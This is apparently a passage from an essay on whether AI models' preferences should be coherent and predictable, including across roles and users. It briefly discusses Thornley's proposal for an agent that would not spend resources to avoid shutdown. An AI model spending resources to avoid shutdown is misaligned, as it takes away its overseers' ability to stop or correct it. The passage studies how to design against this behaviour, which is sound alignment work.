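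Coherence is also different from predictability. The agent that averages expected and worst prizes violates independence, but anyone who knows its rule can predict all its choices. A model could rank 500 outcomes coherently without its ranking helping anyone predict where it would place another one. As Andrews notes, many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices. The trust that Ajayi and colleagues describe requires a model to respond to similar reasons in similar ways, as well as satisfy the axioms, so they tested better and worse versions of the same outcome instead of only fitting utilities to a fixed list.

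This distinction also reduces the conflict with Thornley. His proposed agent would fail a test of completeness, because it chooses at random between short and long runs. But people could still predict that it wouldn't spend resources to avoid shutdown, the behaviour that matters most for his purpose.

### Should coherence extend across roles and users?

Andrews's advice to test coherence within one role at a time makes sense for preferences that come from the user, because an assistant can serve users with different tastes without contradicting itself.

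Thornley suggests that the idea behind his shutdown proposal could apply wherever people want an agent to have preferences within contexts but not between them. For example, an assistant could prefer to serve each client well but have no preference about which client it serves. It would then have no reason to take resources from one client's task to improve another's.

A model's probabilities can reasonably differ between roles if one role is a character in a story, but this is harder to accept when both roles are advisers to users who want the truth and will rely on the answers. Suppose a model with the same information in two sessions tells one employee of a company that an event has a 60% chance and another that it has a 40% chance. A trader could make a Dutch book against the company by betting with both employees, even if each employee's own probabilities were coherent.

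Some preferences should also hold across roles, because users can assign a model roles that its developers never tested. Developers may not mind if a model's favourite painting changes with its role, but they would want it to refuse to help build a biological weapon, whatever its role.
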